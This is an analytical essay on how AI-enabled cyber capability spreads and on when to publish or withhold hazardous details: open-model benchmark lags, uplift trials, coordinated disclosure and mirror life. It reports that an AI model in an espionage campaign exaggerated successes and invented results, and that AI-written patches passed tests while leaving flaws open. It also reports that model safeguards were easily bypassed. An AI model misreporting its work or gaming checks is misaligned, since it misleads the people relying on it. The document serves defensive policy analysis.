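AISI summarised its findings as open models lagging the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for the open models of early and mid 2025. The newer range fits GLM-5.2 but not DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did worse on The Last Ones than Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that had not been at the frontier of hacking ability.

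CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 also has scores for ExploitBench, a public test built on 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The score reflects how far a model gets towards a working attack. GLM-5.2 got 21.4%, against 38.1% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected defenders. Two weeks after CAISI completed that report, its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI gave GLM-5.2's score as 24%. CAISI had stated a standard error of 0.9 points, so chance wouldn't usually produce a gap this large, and the set-up had probably changed in some way. A difference of two or three points between models is therefore weak evidence that one is more capable than the other.

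Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, made a much bigger difference than that. The company announced it on 14 August 2026 and held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen report that in Z.ai's own testing it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Outside tests broadly support this result. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026) reported. In tests by the security firm Irregular, the model completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) described this as the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. CAISI's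 assessment, published on 17 September and quoted by Fasano and colleagues, found that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and gains if customers and officials distrust open Chinese models. They judged GLM-5.3 comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete attacks unaided, and Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, reported the two as close. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, so if the comparison is right, GLM-5.3 lagged it by four to five months. In July AISI had warned that it couldn't predict from its estimate whether open models would repeat Mythos Preview's jump in capability, and GLM-5.3 came close to doing so within weeks.

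All these figures measure the lag from a closed model's release. A developer may have had a stronger model in-house for months, so open models may trail the best existing systems by more than the published lag. A constant lag in months can also mean a growing gap in ability, if the frontier is moving faster than before. The figure is still useful to defenders because, as AISI points out, it approximates how long they have before attackers can get the same abilities without safeguards.

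### What a copy costs

Suppose building a leading model from scratch costs $300 million, and the compute needed for the same ability falls by a factor of three each year, the slowest rate Barnett cites. Three years later, building a model with that ability would cost about $11 million, which many more companies and every government could pay. If someone has released the weights, a newcomer needs to pay only to run the model.

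AISI estimated that a full-length attempt at one of its simulated attacks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. With $1,000, an attacker could make about 12 attempts with Opus 4.6 or 840 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The extra attempts help only if the weaker model fails by chance rather than because it lacks a skill the attack needs. AISI couldn't tell whether the open models stalled on long attacks because they lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or because they couldn't keep planning and acting over so many steps. Even so, a capability has spread further when $1,000 buys 840 attempts than when it buys 12, and a table of benchmark scores doesn't show that difference.

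Safeguards make misuse only slightly harder in these models. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused in ten tasks that asked it to develop an attack step by step. Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple methods. Anyone with the weights can also train the model to stop refusing.

### Uplift to people without expertise

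None of these measures shows whether a beginner could do anything with the model. Finding that out requires an uplift study. Researchers choose a safe task that requires the same skills as the dangerous one. They recruit people with a known level of training and randomly assign them to use either the AI system or ordinary tools such as a search engine, with the same amount of time for both groups. Graders who don't know who was in which group mark the work, and the difference between the groups' results is the uplift.

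The difference a model makes can be hard to detect. Suppose that 10 of 100 people succeed without the model and 20 of 100 succeed with it, an apparent uplift of 10 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is √(0.1 × 0.9/100 + 0.2 × 0.8/100), or 5 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 19.8 points. The result is consistent with the model helping very little or a great deal. OpenAI had this problem in an early trial, reported in January 2024. Fifty biology experts and fifty students worked on questions about creating a biological threat, some with GPT-4 and some without. Accuracy with the model was higher by 0.88 points out of 10 among the experts and 0.25 among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. GPT-4 is long obsolete, but a trial of that size would still be too small to reliably detect modest help from a current model.

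*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) groups the possible failures under four kinds of validity already used in other experimental sciences. Statistical validity requires enough participants. Internal validity requires that the model alone caused the difference, which is doubtful if people in the control group use a chatbot at home. Construct validity requires that the safe task be a good stand-in for the dangerous one. External validity requires that the result hold outside the study, for instance for a determined attacker with a year rather than a paid volunteer with an afternoon.

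In a trial of an AI system, unlike a drug trial, the developer may replace the model before the study is over. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 people who run such studies. The solutions they documented include shared libraries of standard tasks and test systems that record versions, so that a later team can tell exactly what an earlier one tested.

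Governments have no settled rules for uplift studies yet, and NIST is still taking comments on its draft, Special Publication 2400-801, which *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced on 24 November. How much of a study to publish is a hard question for any such standard. Kelly and colleagues add a fifth principle, covering transparency and repeatability, to the four kinds of validity. Outsiders can repeat a study only if they have its tasks and instructions. Researchers can post these for a study of office work, but in a study of virus handling, the tasks, the participants' notes and the conversations that helped most are all technical specifics that should stay private. The researchers can still publish the number and background of the participants, the time allowed, the tools each group had, and the uplift with its confidence interval. They can also give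 the materials to another qualified tester, who reruns the study. Readers would have to trust two teams instead of checking for themselves, which is weaker than ordinary scientific openness but much better than an unexplained statement that the risk is low.

### Why the number of holders matters

Suppose each holder of a capability misuses it with probability p in a given year, and that holders act independently. The chance that nobody misuses it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself once for each of the N holders, so the chance of at least one misuse is

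1 − (1 − p)^N

With p at 0.1%, the yearly chance is about 0.5% for five holders and about 63% for a thousand. It passes 50% at 693 holders, even though each is as trustworthy as the original five.

Real holders don't act independently, because a war, a widely shared way around a model's safeguards or a much-publicised attack can push many of them towards misuse in the same year. If p stays the same, this correlation lowers the chance of at least one misuse. If all thousand holders always did the same thing, that chance would be only 0.1%, but a year with any misuse would have a thousand. Defenders who can handle one incident a year might therefore prefer independent holders.

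The formula also assumes that p is the same for every holder, which is a more serious error. The first five holders are usually large companies with lawyers and security staff, while the next thousand include anyone determined enough to get the capability. If 990 of those thousand each have a 0.1% chance of misusing it, and the other ten are criminals who each have a 20% chance, the chance of at least one misuse is 96%. Nobody knows the true values of p, so the formula can't be used for prediction, but it shows why officials need to know who the holders are as well as how many there are, and why a single open-weight release can matter more than several new closed-weight developers.

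### Publishing facts about diffusion

Once a model's weights are public, its scores, running costs and lag behind the leading models are mostly safe to publish, since anyone with the hardware could measure them. The main objection is that rivals can use these figures to see how close they are to each other. A company that learns it is four months behind may raise more money and try harder, and the company in front may respond by cutting its safety tests short.

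The objection is weak for public tests, because rivals already know how their models compare. Z.ai compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5 on ExploitBench a month before CAISI published anything about GLM-5.3. The objection is stronger for private tests. DeepSeek couldn't run PortBench, so it learned from CAISI that its model trailed Opus 4.6 by 16 points on a kind of programming it might otherwise have thought it had mastered. The result showed DeepSeek where to improve, but not how. It also showed everyone deciding whether to use the model, or preparing for others to misuse it, that DeepSeek's own results had understated the lag by about six months. That benefit seems to outweigh the help to DeepSeek.

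Disclosing capability details is harder to justify for models that nobody has released. If a government announced that an unreleased American model could complete The Last Ones every time, foreign developers would learn that this was achievable, and spies would know the model was worth stealing. Naming the only two companies that have a capability would carry the same risk. Officials can instead give a range, such as "fewer than five developers, none of which has released the weights", so that hospitals and banks still learn that the danger is real but not yet widespread.

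### How far the harm travels

Epidemiologists measure spread by the reproduction number R, the average number of new cases that each case causes, and the same measure works for computer worms. If R is 2, a single case leads to 1,024 new ones in the tenth round. If R is one half, a single case leads on average to one more before the chain dies out, because ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … adds up to 1. A small change in R near 1 can therefore turn a local incident into a global one.

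Whether a harm spreads on its own also determines which measure of diffusion matters. Scam emails don't spread this way, so their total harm grows with the average number of misuses, N × p (the number of holders times the chance that each misuses the capability), and a government can tolerate some. An engineered virus with a reproduction number R well above 1 may need only one release to cause widespread harm, so the chance of at least one misuse matters most. For such a harm, going from five holders to a thousand could matter more than any improvement in the model.

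Officials can usually publish whether a harm spreads by itself, how fast, and through what kind of contact. Network managers need this to decide whether to disconnect, and health officials need it to decide whether to close schools. Once an outbreak has begun, an attacker can see most of it anyway. Publication does more harm before an outbreak, because an estimate that one particular virus would spread easily singles it out from thousands of candidates. It is best, then, to describe the class of virus. A statement such as "Viruses of this family could adapt to spread through the air between people" lets a health ministry order vaccines and masks without revealing the strain or the changes it would need. This only partly solves the problem, as the bird flu reviewers found, because surveillance laboratories need those details.

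### Choosing the victims

Stuxnet and NotPetya, two computer worms of the 2010s, differed in targetability, which is how selectively someone can aim a capability. Security researchers discovered Stuxnet in 2010, and by September of that year it had infected about 100,000 computers, most of them in Iran, according to the security company Symantec. It did no deliberate damage on nearly all of them, because it interfered with machinery only where it found a particular arrangement of industrial controllers and motors. That arrangement matched the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where Stuxnet may have broken about 1,000 centrifuges.

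The NotPetya worm entered through an update to accounting software that businesses in Ukraine used to file taxes in June 2017, so whoever released it was evidently targeting Ukraine. But nothing in the worm limited the damage to Ukraine, and it wiped computers wherever it could reach them, including those of the Danish shipping company Maersk and the American drug maker Merck. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military, yet the worm also hit Rosneft, the Russian state oil company. A White House assessment put the total damage at more than $10 billion.

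Both worms had a selective starting point but spread well beyond it. Officials assessing a capability's targetability should therefore look at where the damage falls as well as where the attack begins.

Weapons that can be limited to chosen targets appeal to users who have something to lose. A government that attacks an enemy's power plant doesn't want to black out its allies, its own companies or a neutral country that might retaliate, and the laws of war forbid attacks that can't distinguish soldiers from civilians. Spies want to be selective because each extra victim makes discovery more likely. A weapon that hits everyone deters such users, which is one reason states have been wary of contagious pathogens. They would be less wary if such a weapon could spare their own side.

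Other users don't need selectivity or can't achieve it. A group that wants as many deaths as possible gains nothing from sparing people, and a criminal who demands ransom may not care which company pays. Precision also takes a lot of preparation. Stuxnet's makers had to know in detail how the Natanz plant was equipped, which would have put off almost anyone except a state. The choice of victim can also help identify the attacker, because few governments had a reason to sabotage Natanz. More selective capabilities tend to reduce the damage of each attack but increase the number of governments willing to attack, and whether that makes the world safer depends on who holds them.

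AI may reduce the human work needed to prepare targeted attacks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a very selective campaign in which a group that the company believed to be working for the Chinese state used its Claude model against roughly 30 chosen organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The intruders got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. It also found that the model sometimes exaggerated its successes or invented results, so the operators still had to check them.

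Anthropic published the number and kinds of targets but not their names. A bank could learn that a capable group was interested in its industry, while other attackers couldn't learn which banks had been breached and might still be vulnerable. Anthropic notified the affected organisations directly. Victims are also more likely to cooperate with a company if they expect it to keep their names private. Some security researchers complained that the report lacked the technical traces that would have let them search their own networks for the same intruders. The complaint was fair, because defenders who know only the number and kinds of targets have reason to worry but don't know where to look. Anthropic could have sent the traces privately to security teams without changing the public account.

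Describing a victim by category conceals its identity only if the category has enough members. "A chemical manufacturer" could be any of thousands of firms, but "a chemical manufacturer in Luxembourg" might be one of a handful. Officials can reduce the risk of identifying the victim by widening the category until it contains, say, at least 50 organisations.

Naming an exposed sector is harder to defend. If a ministry announces that small water companies can't stop a certain kind of attack, it helps attackers choose a target. Most criminals would learn little from the announcement, because they scan the whole internet for weak machines instead of choosing a sector first. A state or a terrorist group looking for the most painful target is more likely to use it. The number of exposed organisations is a better guide to whether officials should warn publicly. Officials can telephone five pipeline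 operators in an afternoon without telling anyone else. They can't privately warn tens of thousands of water companies, because a message to that many people will leak, and those who miss it will stay exposed. For a sector of that size, a public warning is usually right, preferably with a protective step that a small company can take the same day.

Even a general statement that a capability is precise can do harm, because it may interest governments that had avoided the capability for fear of hitting the wrong people. Large states can test its precision themselves, so secrecy would mainly keep this information from smaller states. But legislators and military lawyers need to know how precise a capability is before they can decide whether their own government may lawfully use it. Officials can tell them what share of the damage in tests fell on intended targets, and withhold the conditions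 that made the attack selective.

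## Defences: whether protection exists and how long it takes

Even a widely available and precisely aimed capability does little damage if its targets are well protected. Officials can measure the availability of defences by asking whether a fix exists, who can get it, how long adoption takes, and what share of known weaknesses has been fixed. Defences against a single danger can do well on one of these questions and poorly on another. For example, a phone maker might fix a flaw within a week, but if half the phones in use are too old for updates, their owners can't get the fix.

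Getting a fix installed across machines often takes longer than writing it. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that a patch for ordinary office software can take more than six months to reach 90% of a company's machines. In one study, silent automatic updates patched half of the vulnerable machines in 27 days, compared with 41 days for manual updates. But these medians leave out the slower half of machines, and an attacker may need only one unpatched machine, so the time to reach 90% is usually more useful.

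The protection may be an AI system. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source projects access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find flaws in their software before attackers did. Everyone else had to wait for the partners' patches. Anthropic at first restricted what partners could say about their findings. According to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*, the company later let them inform other firms' security teams, government agencies, maintainers, journalists and the public. Some members of Congress had worried that the restrictions would hinder defence elsewhere.

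### Why gaps are hard to publish

Defence availability is the hardest of the three properties to discuss openly, because attackers can use a list of gaps, but defenders can fix only the gaps they know about. Suppose a ministry finds that 40 hospitals run a remote-access program with a known flaw. If it publishes their names, attackers no longer have to scan for them. If it tells nobody, the hospitals won't install the patch. The ministry could phone all 40, but that wouldn't inform the legislators who fund hospital computers. To inform them without identifying the hospitals, it could publish that about one hospital in ten has not installed the March patch.

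Publishing an average like this protects the hospitals only if most of them have the defence. If none has it, attackers learn from the average that every hospital is vulnerable. The hospitals then have nothing to install, but they may still be able to disconnect machines, keep offline backups or pay for research. Officials therefore have a good case for announcing that nobody has a defence only when the people at risk can take some such step before attackers can use the news.

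Anthropic (2026) keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found in open-source software, which lets outsiders count the serious flaws awaiting a fix without learning where they are. For each flaw, Anthropic posts a hash, a short string computed from the full report. Reconstructing the report from the hash is impractical, but anyone who later receives the report can recompute the hash to check that the report hasn't changed. A match doesn't prove that the flaw is real. Until Anthropic notifies the software's maintainers, the ledger contains only the hash and a date. Anthropic adds the status and severity once it has sent the report, and the project and type of flaw when the agreed period of secrecy ends.

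### Coordinated disclosure

The ledger builds on coordinated disclosure, the practice of reporting a flaw first to those who can fix it and, after a set delay, to the public. A researcher who finds a flaw confirms it, usually by building an input that triggers it, and sends a private report to the vendor or the project's maintainers. The delay is counted from the day of that report. The vendor reproduces the problem, judges its severity, identifies the affected versions, and writes and tests a fix. If other products contain the same code, their makers may get advance notice so that all can release patches together. The vendor then publishes the patch and an advisory, usually with a CVE number, the public identifier for a disclosed flaw. After the delay, the researcher publishes the technical details, which lets other defenders check the fix and look for similar mistakes.

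Researchers who report a flaw to a vendor commonly wait 90 days before publishing it. Vendors need much of that time. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that reports flaws to vendors, allows 120 days. In a sample of 1,417 of its advisories, Lbath and colleagues found that the median time to a fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The deadline exists because vendors would have little reason to hurry if they could keep a flaw secret indefinitely.

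Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for serious software flaws, applies its disclosure deadline strictly. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the team publishes the details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it to the vendor, whether or not the vendor has released a patch by then. If attackers are already using the flaw, the period is seven days. The team has made five exceptions in 12 years. It also names the vendor and product soon after making a report, which is the simplest kind of property statement. Administrators learn that a patch is probably coming, while attackers learn only that a large program contains a serious flaw, which they would have assumed anyway.

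Until recently, Project Zero's disclosure policy gave users an extra 30 days to install a patch before the details of the flaw came out. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced on 13 November that Project Zero had dropped this period and would cut the remaining delay before disclosure to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Silvanovich explained that AI had made attackers more likely to find the same flaw during the delay. It had also made it much faster to work out a flaw by comparing the code before and after a patch, so the extra 30 days gave users a "false sense of secrecy".

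Project Zero is shortening its deadline gradually because the vendors it consulted warned that a sudden cut could backfire. Attackers would get details of unfixed flaws while companies were still improving their processes. Engineers might neglect worse flaws that other people had reported with no deadline. Some vendors might decide they couldn't meet the deadline and stop trying. A 30-day period may be long enough for a browser that updates itself, but not for the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026, because replacing a cryptographic standard takes years.

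### A small model of silence and publication

The following model is only an illustration, but it shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a flaw takes T years to fix if everyone keeps quiet, and attackers independently rediscover it at a rate of r a year. Users are safe until the rediscovery and exposed from then until the fix. At time t, the chance that attackers have already found the flaw is 1 − e^(−rt). Adding this up over the whole period gives the expected exposure under silence:

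T − (1 − e^(−rT)) / r

Publication exposes everyone immediately, but the emergency it creates cuts the fixing time to S years, so the exposure lasts S years. The results below assume that T is one year and S is three months.

| Rediscovery rate r | Exposure under silence | Exposure after publication | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.03 years (11 days) | 0.25 years (91 days) | Silence |
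| 0.6 | 0.25 years (91 days) | 0.25 years (91 days) | About equal |
| 1 | 0.37 years (134 days) | 0.25 years (91 days) | Publication |

The fixing time matters more than the rediscovery rate. When rT is small, the exposure under silence is roughly rT²/2, so halving the fixing time cuts the exposure to a quarter. This supports coordinated disclosure. At a rediscovery rate of 1, a vendor that quietly fixes a flaw in 90 days leaves its users exposed for about 10 days on average, compared with 134 days under a year of silence and 91 days if the flaw is published immediately. A 30-day fix reduces this to just over one day. If the vendor misses the deadline, its users lose this benefit once the researcher publishes.

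The model makes the generous assumption that a flaw known to one spy agency is as harmful as a flaw every criminal can read about. If a year of public exposure does more than four times the damage of a year of private exposure, silence does less damage at any rediscovery rate, because silent exposure lasts at most a year and S is a quarter of a year. The model also assumes the danger ends when the fix is complete, but anyone who studies a released patch can find the flaw while users are still installing the patch. And r should count only rediscovery by attackers, because when an honest researcher finds the flaw again, the vendor gets a second report and nobody is worse off.

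### How often someone else finds the same flaw

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the American research institute RAND, examined a private collection of zero-days (flaws that the vendor doesn't know about). According to CyberScoop, other people had discovered about 5.7% of a given stockpile after one year and 40% after 14 years, the longest interval in the data. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* gave a figure of less than 1% for the first 90 days. At these rates, a government that kept a flaw secret would run little risk of someone else using it against its own citizens.

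But owners of such collections have good reason to keep flaws that other people are unlikely to find. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, instead looked at more than 2,600 flaws in the records of software projects and counted those that two different parties had reported. The overall rate was 12.7%, with individual rates ranging from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for Android. These are corrected figures, because the first version of the paper relied on duplicate labels in Chrome's database. Herr and Schneier (2017) acknowledged in *What You See Is What You Get* that many of those labels came from Google's automated testing system or from one person reporting a flaw twice.

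These percentages aren't annual rates, and they are little help in estimating r without knowing how soon the second report arrived. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. For Android, this means at least 13% of the flaws had a second report within a month. If that pace lasted all year, r would be about 1.7. It probably wouldn't last, since people often search the same new code at the same time and then move on. But even before modern AI, the risk of rediscovery was heavily concentrated in the first weeks of secrecy.

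By 2026, software maintainers were receiving many more duplicate bug reports. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimated that "maybe a third" of the valid security bugs in Samba, a widely used file-sharing program, had been reported more than once. The same discussion quotes a Red Hat engineer who saw independent groups using AI find the same flaws before the agreed publication date. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* quotes Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, complaining of "enormous duplication" on its security mailing list. The kernel project now tells people to treat any bug they found with AI as already public. It still asks them not to post the input that triggers the bug, so a public report should describe the flaw without supplying a ready-made attack.

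Bagnall didn't say how long the duplicates took to arrive, so the estimate of one third doesn't give a single value for r. If they arrived within a year, r is about 0.4, which favours silence in the example above. If they arrived within 90 days, r is about 1.6, which favours publication. The estimate also counts only honest reports, so it leaves out attackers who find a flaw and don't report it.

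The duplicates in Anthropic's ledger are weak evidence that other people find and fix flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's findings, so the company's models were rediscovering their own bugs. The security company VulnCheck counted 1,670 duplicates, up from two in September, and took them as a sign of outside discovery in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck's earlier look at the ledger gives a better example, a flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL that the security firm AISLE had found and helped to fix well before Anthropic reported it.

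Experiments suggest that r varies greatly between kinds of software. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether ten small or cheap models could find real AI-discovered flaws when given the source files that contained them. Every model found 21 of the flaws, 18 of them in JavaScript or PHP, which many websites use. No model found another 11, nine of them in C, the language of most operating systems. Scanning a file repeatedly found more flaws, and dividing the scans among different models found more still, because the models missed different flaws.

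*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested models on six harder flaws linked to Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and the open-weight Kimi K2 found none. Both experiments made the task easier by giving each model the right file to search, though an attacker with a cheap model can scan every file in a project. Both also predate GLM-5.3, which gave attackers a much stronger free tool. RAND's figure of 0.06 now looks far too low for web software that many people scan with the same tools, but it may still be about right for some subtle flaws in C code.

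The number of people searching for vulnerabilities has also grown. Lbath and colleagues counted 10,326 distinct finders in the credits of CVE records from January to October 2026, up from 3,987 in the same months of 2025. Finders with no earlier record received 70% of the credits. Many of them probably rely on a few popular models, which would lead them to the same flaws.

### How fast the repairs arrive

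Software makers and others, such as security researchers, published 89,749 records of software flaws (CVEs) from January to October 2026, more than double the 39,638 published in the same months of 2025, according to Lbath and colleagues. The monthly count rose from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. By mid-November the year's total had passed 100,000, and the share that attackers exploited had stayed near 1.4%, as Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. At that rate, attackers would have exploited about 1,400 of the year's flaws, and defenders mostly can't tell in advance which ones.

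Maintainers fix flaws more slowly than AI finds them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports VulnCheck's November breakdown of Anthropic's ledger, which had 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws they knew about. Anthropic's page lists 629 fixes out of 5,087 reports, or about 12%.

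KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) reconciled the two counts. VulnCheck counted the flaws labelled "fixed" in the ledger, while Anthropic counted every reported flaw for which maintainers had since released a patch, even if they hadn't answered the report. The larger figure is the better measure of repairs. Both companies have an interest in the result, since VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells the model. Neither figure includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. The ledger grew by 4,613 entries between early September and early November, so a low share of fixes partly reflects how little time maintainers had to deal with recent reports.

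The share of repairs varies with how the reports reach the people who own the code, as these figures from Lbath and colleagues show.

| Programme | How the reports arrive | Reported | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days (2021) | Built into the project's own testing | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| Google's Big Sleep (October 2026) | A few carefully chosen reports | 87 | 82 | 94% |
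| OpenAI's Patch the Planet (November 2026) | In bulk | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| Anthropic, after review by a security firm (November 2026) | In bulk | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly (November 2026) | In bulk | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

The programmes differ in the age, severity and quality of their reports, so the method of delivery doesn't explain the whole gap. Checking reports takes a lot of work. By October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) put the total at more than 29,000 candidate flaws, of which people had reviewed only about 6,000. In early November there were 37,966. Outside firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% of those as real, but the rate for the unchecked flaws is unknown.

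When Anthropic sends unreviewed reports, the maintainers have to check them. The developers of curl, a program that transfers data for many other programs, had 34 such reports under public review. They found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low in severity, and they had yet to assess the other nine when VulnCheck wrote. An official who saw only the number of candidate vulnerabilities would greatly overestimate the danger and also overestimate how much the programme had done for defence.

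AI can both find software flaws and write patches for them, but it is less reliable at writing patches. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to repair six complex flaws under varied conditions (*Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*). The models seldom closed every route to an attack without changing how the program behaved. They often blocked only some of the routes, or added a check that passed the tests but left the cause in place. A dashboard that counts patches would record many of these failures as fixes, so a measure of the share of flaws closed should count only verified repairs.

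The outlook is better for companies that scan their own code, because they have the engineers to act on the results. Lbath and colleagues found three vendors that shipped fixes at many times their earlier rate. From 2020 to 2023, Chrome's developers took a median of 50 days to fix outside reports. In 2026 the median was 36 to 45 days, and 16 to 26 days when a report named an AI system as the finder. Funding engineers at small open-source projects would therefore probably do more for defence than another scanner would.

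Attackers have not visibly sped up either. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have used. Among flaws added within 90 days of their publication, the median time from publication to listing was between two and five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. This is hard to reconcile with Project Zero's view that defenders should assume no delay between a patch and an attack. Laboratory results support that view, however, because Mythos Preview built working browser attacks from public patches within hours. Lbath and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may not yet use such systems widely, or may use them in ways that the catalogues miss. Disclosure deadlines take years to change, so Project Zero has good reason to plan for what attackers can already do.

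Bagnall instead sees the speed of these attacks as a reason for distributors of the software to coordinate privately before releasing a patch. If the patch reveals the flaw, they all need to release it at the same time. Faster rediscovery is a reason to shorten the period of secrecy, but distributors still need a short one to coordinate.

### Mirror life, a danger with no defence

Coordinated disclosure assumes that somebody can write a fix. In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned about mirror life, a danger for which no adequate defence exists. Their article in *Science*, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala and colleagues, 2024), came with a technical report of about 300 pages.

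Many of life's molecules are "handed", like gloves. Proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. According to the technical report, it would not necessarily starve on ordinary food, because some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no handedness. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by molecular shape, and the viruses that prey on bacteria recognise their hosts the same way, so a mirror bacterium might escape both. The scientists concluded that it could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants and spread through the environment with few natural enemies. Researchers might develop drugs for human patients, but nobody could treat the world's forests and wild animals.

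The warning about mirror bacteria revealed what Bostrom calls an idea hazard, of the most serious kind, but there were several reasons to publish it. Nobody could build a mirror bacterium, and the scientists thought it would take at least another decade and a large investment, so the warning gave no attacker a usable weapon. The goal was already public, and Kate Adamala, the first author, had worked towards a mirror cell before abandoning the project over its risks. The people most likely to create the danger were well-meaning researchers, who would stop only if they knew why they should. The scientists also had to go public to have others scrutinise their conclusions and to persuade funders to refuse support for making mirror bacteria.

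No fix is in prospect here, so T in the exposure model has no end, and the useful quantity is the yearly chance that somebody builds the organism. If that chance is 2%, the average wait is 50 years, and a warning that halves that chance adds another 50. A warning could instead raise the chance by inspiring a determined group. In this case the reduction seems likely to be much larger than the increase, because such a group would need the skills and equipment of a major research programme, and after the warning the programme's members would recognise what they were being asked to make.

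Critics objected mainly that the proposal would hold back ordinary science. Andrew Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, compared it to banning the transistor for fear of cybercrime decades later. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 against stopping work on mirror molecules, which could make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. The *Science* article had not proposed banning these molecules, but some of the tools for making them would also help someone build a mirror cell. The hardest case is a mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that makes proteins, because it would make the drugs easier to manufacture but remove one of the main obstacles to mirror life.

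In 2025 scientists met in Paris and Manchester to debate which research to restrict, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* included mirror life in its annual statement on threats to humanity and noted that the international community still had no plan to deal with it. Within about a year, the warning had persuaded many of the researchers closest to the work, but it had not yet led to a binding rule anywhere or a way to protect an ecosystem.

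## The argument for keeping technical specifics private

The scientists who warned about mirror life could speak openly because nobody yet had a method for building it. Once someone has a working method for causing harm, the case for keeping it private rests on five claims:

1. Some people want to cause serious harm and lack the knowledge to do it.
2. The technical specific would give them that knowledge.
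3. Withholding it hinders them more than it hinders defenders.
4. The secret will last long enough to matter.
5. Secrecy costs less than the harm it prevents.

Each claim is about one exploit, recipe or design, so the argument can hold for one detail in a document and fail for another. The argument is also weaker than it sounds, because an official who was 80% sure of each claim, and treated them as independent, would be only about 33% sure that all five were true.

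### Who could use the knowledge

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) explains that the danger of a piece of information depends on who might get it. Only something like a state can build a nuclear weapon, even if everyone knows how, but one person can exploit a flaw in a bank's software.

Keeping technical specifics private can hinder groups that have money and staff but are stuck on one hard step. It often makes less difference to intelligence agencies, which can work out the specifics unaided, or to lone amateurs, who couldn't use them. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the federal judge Robert Warren was worried about a group of the first kind when he stopped a magazine from explaining how the hydrogen bomb works. He conceded that nobody builds such a bomb in a basement, but found that the article could help a medium-sized country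 "by-pass blind alleys". AI probably enlarges this middle group. A model that can troubleshoot laboratory work or write attack code gives novices skills they used to lack, so the details they still lack matter more.

Lewis and colleagues argue that whether an easy discovery is safe to publish depends on the attackers. If they are few and sophisticated, they probably have the information already, and publishing it mainly helps defenders. Publishing is risky when attackers are numerous and unskilled, because many of them would never have made even an easy discovery themselves.

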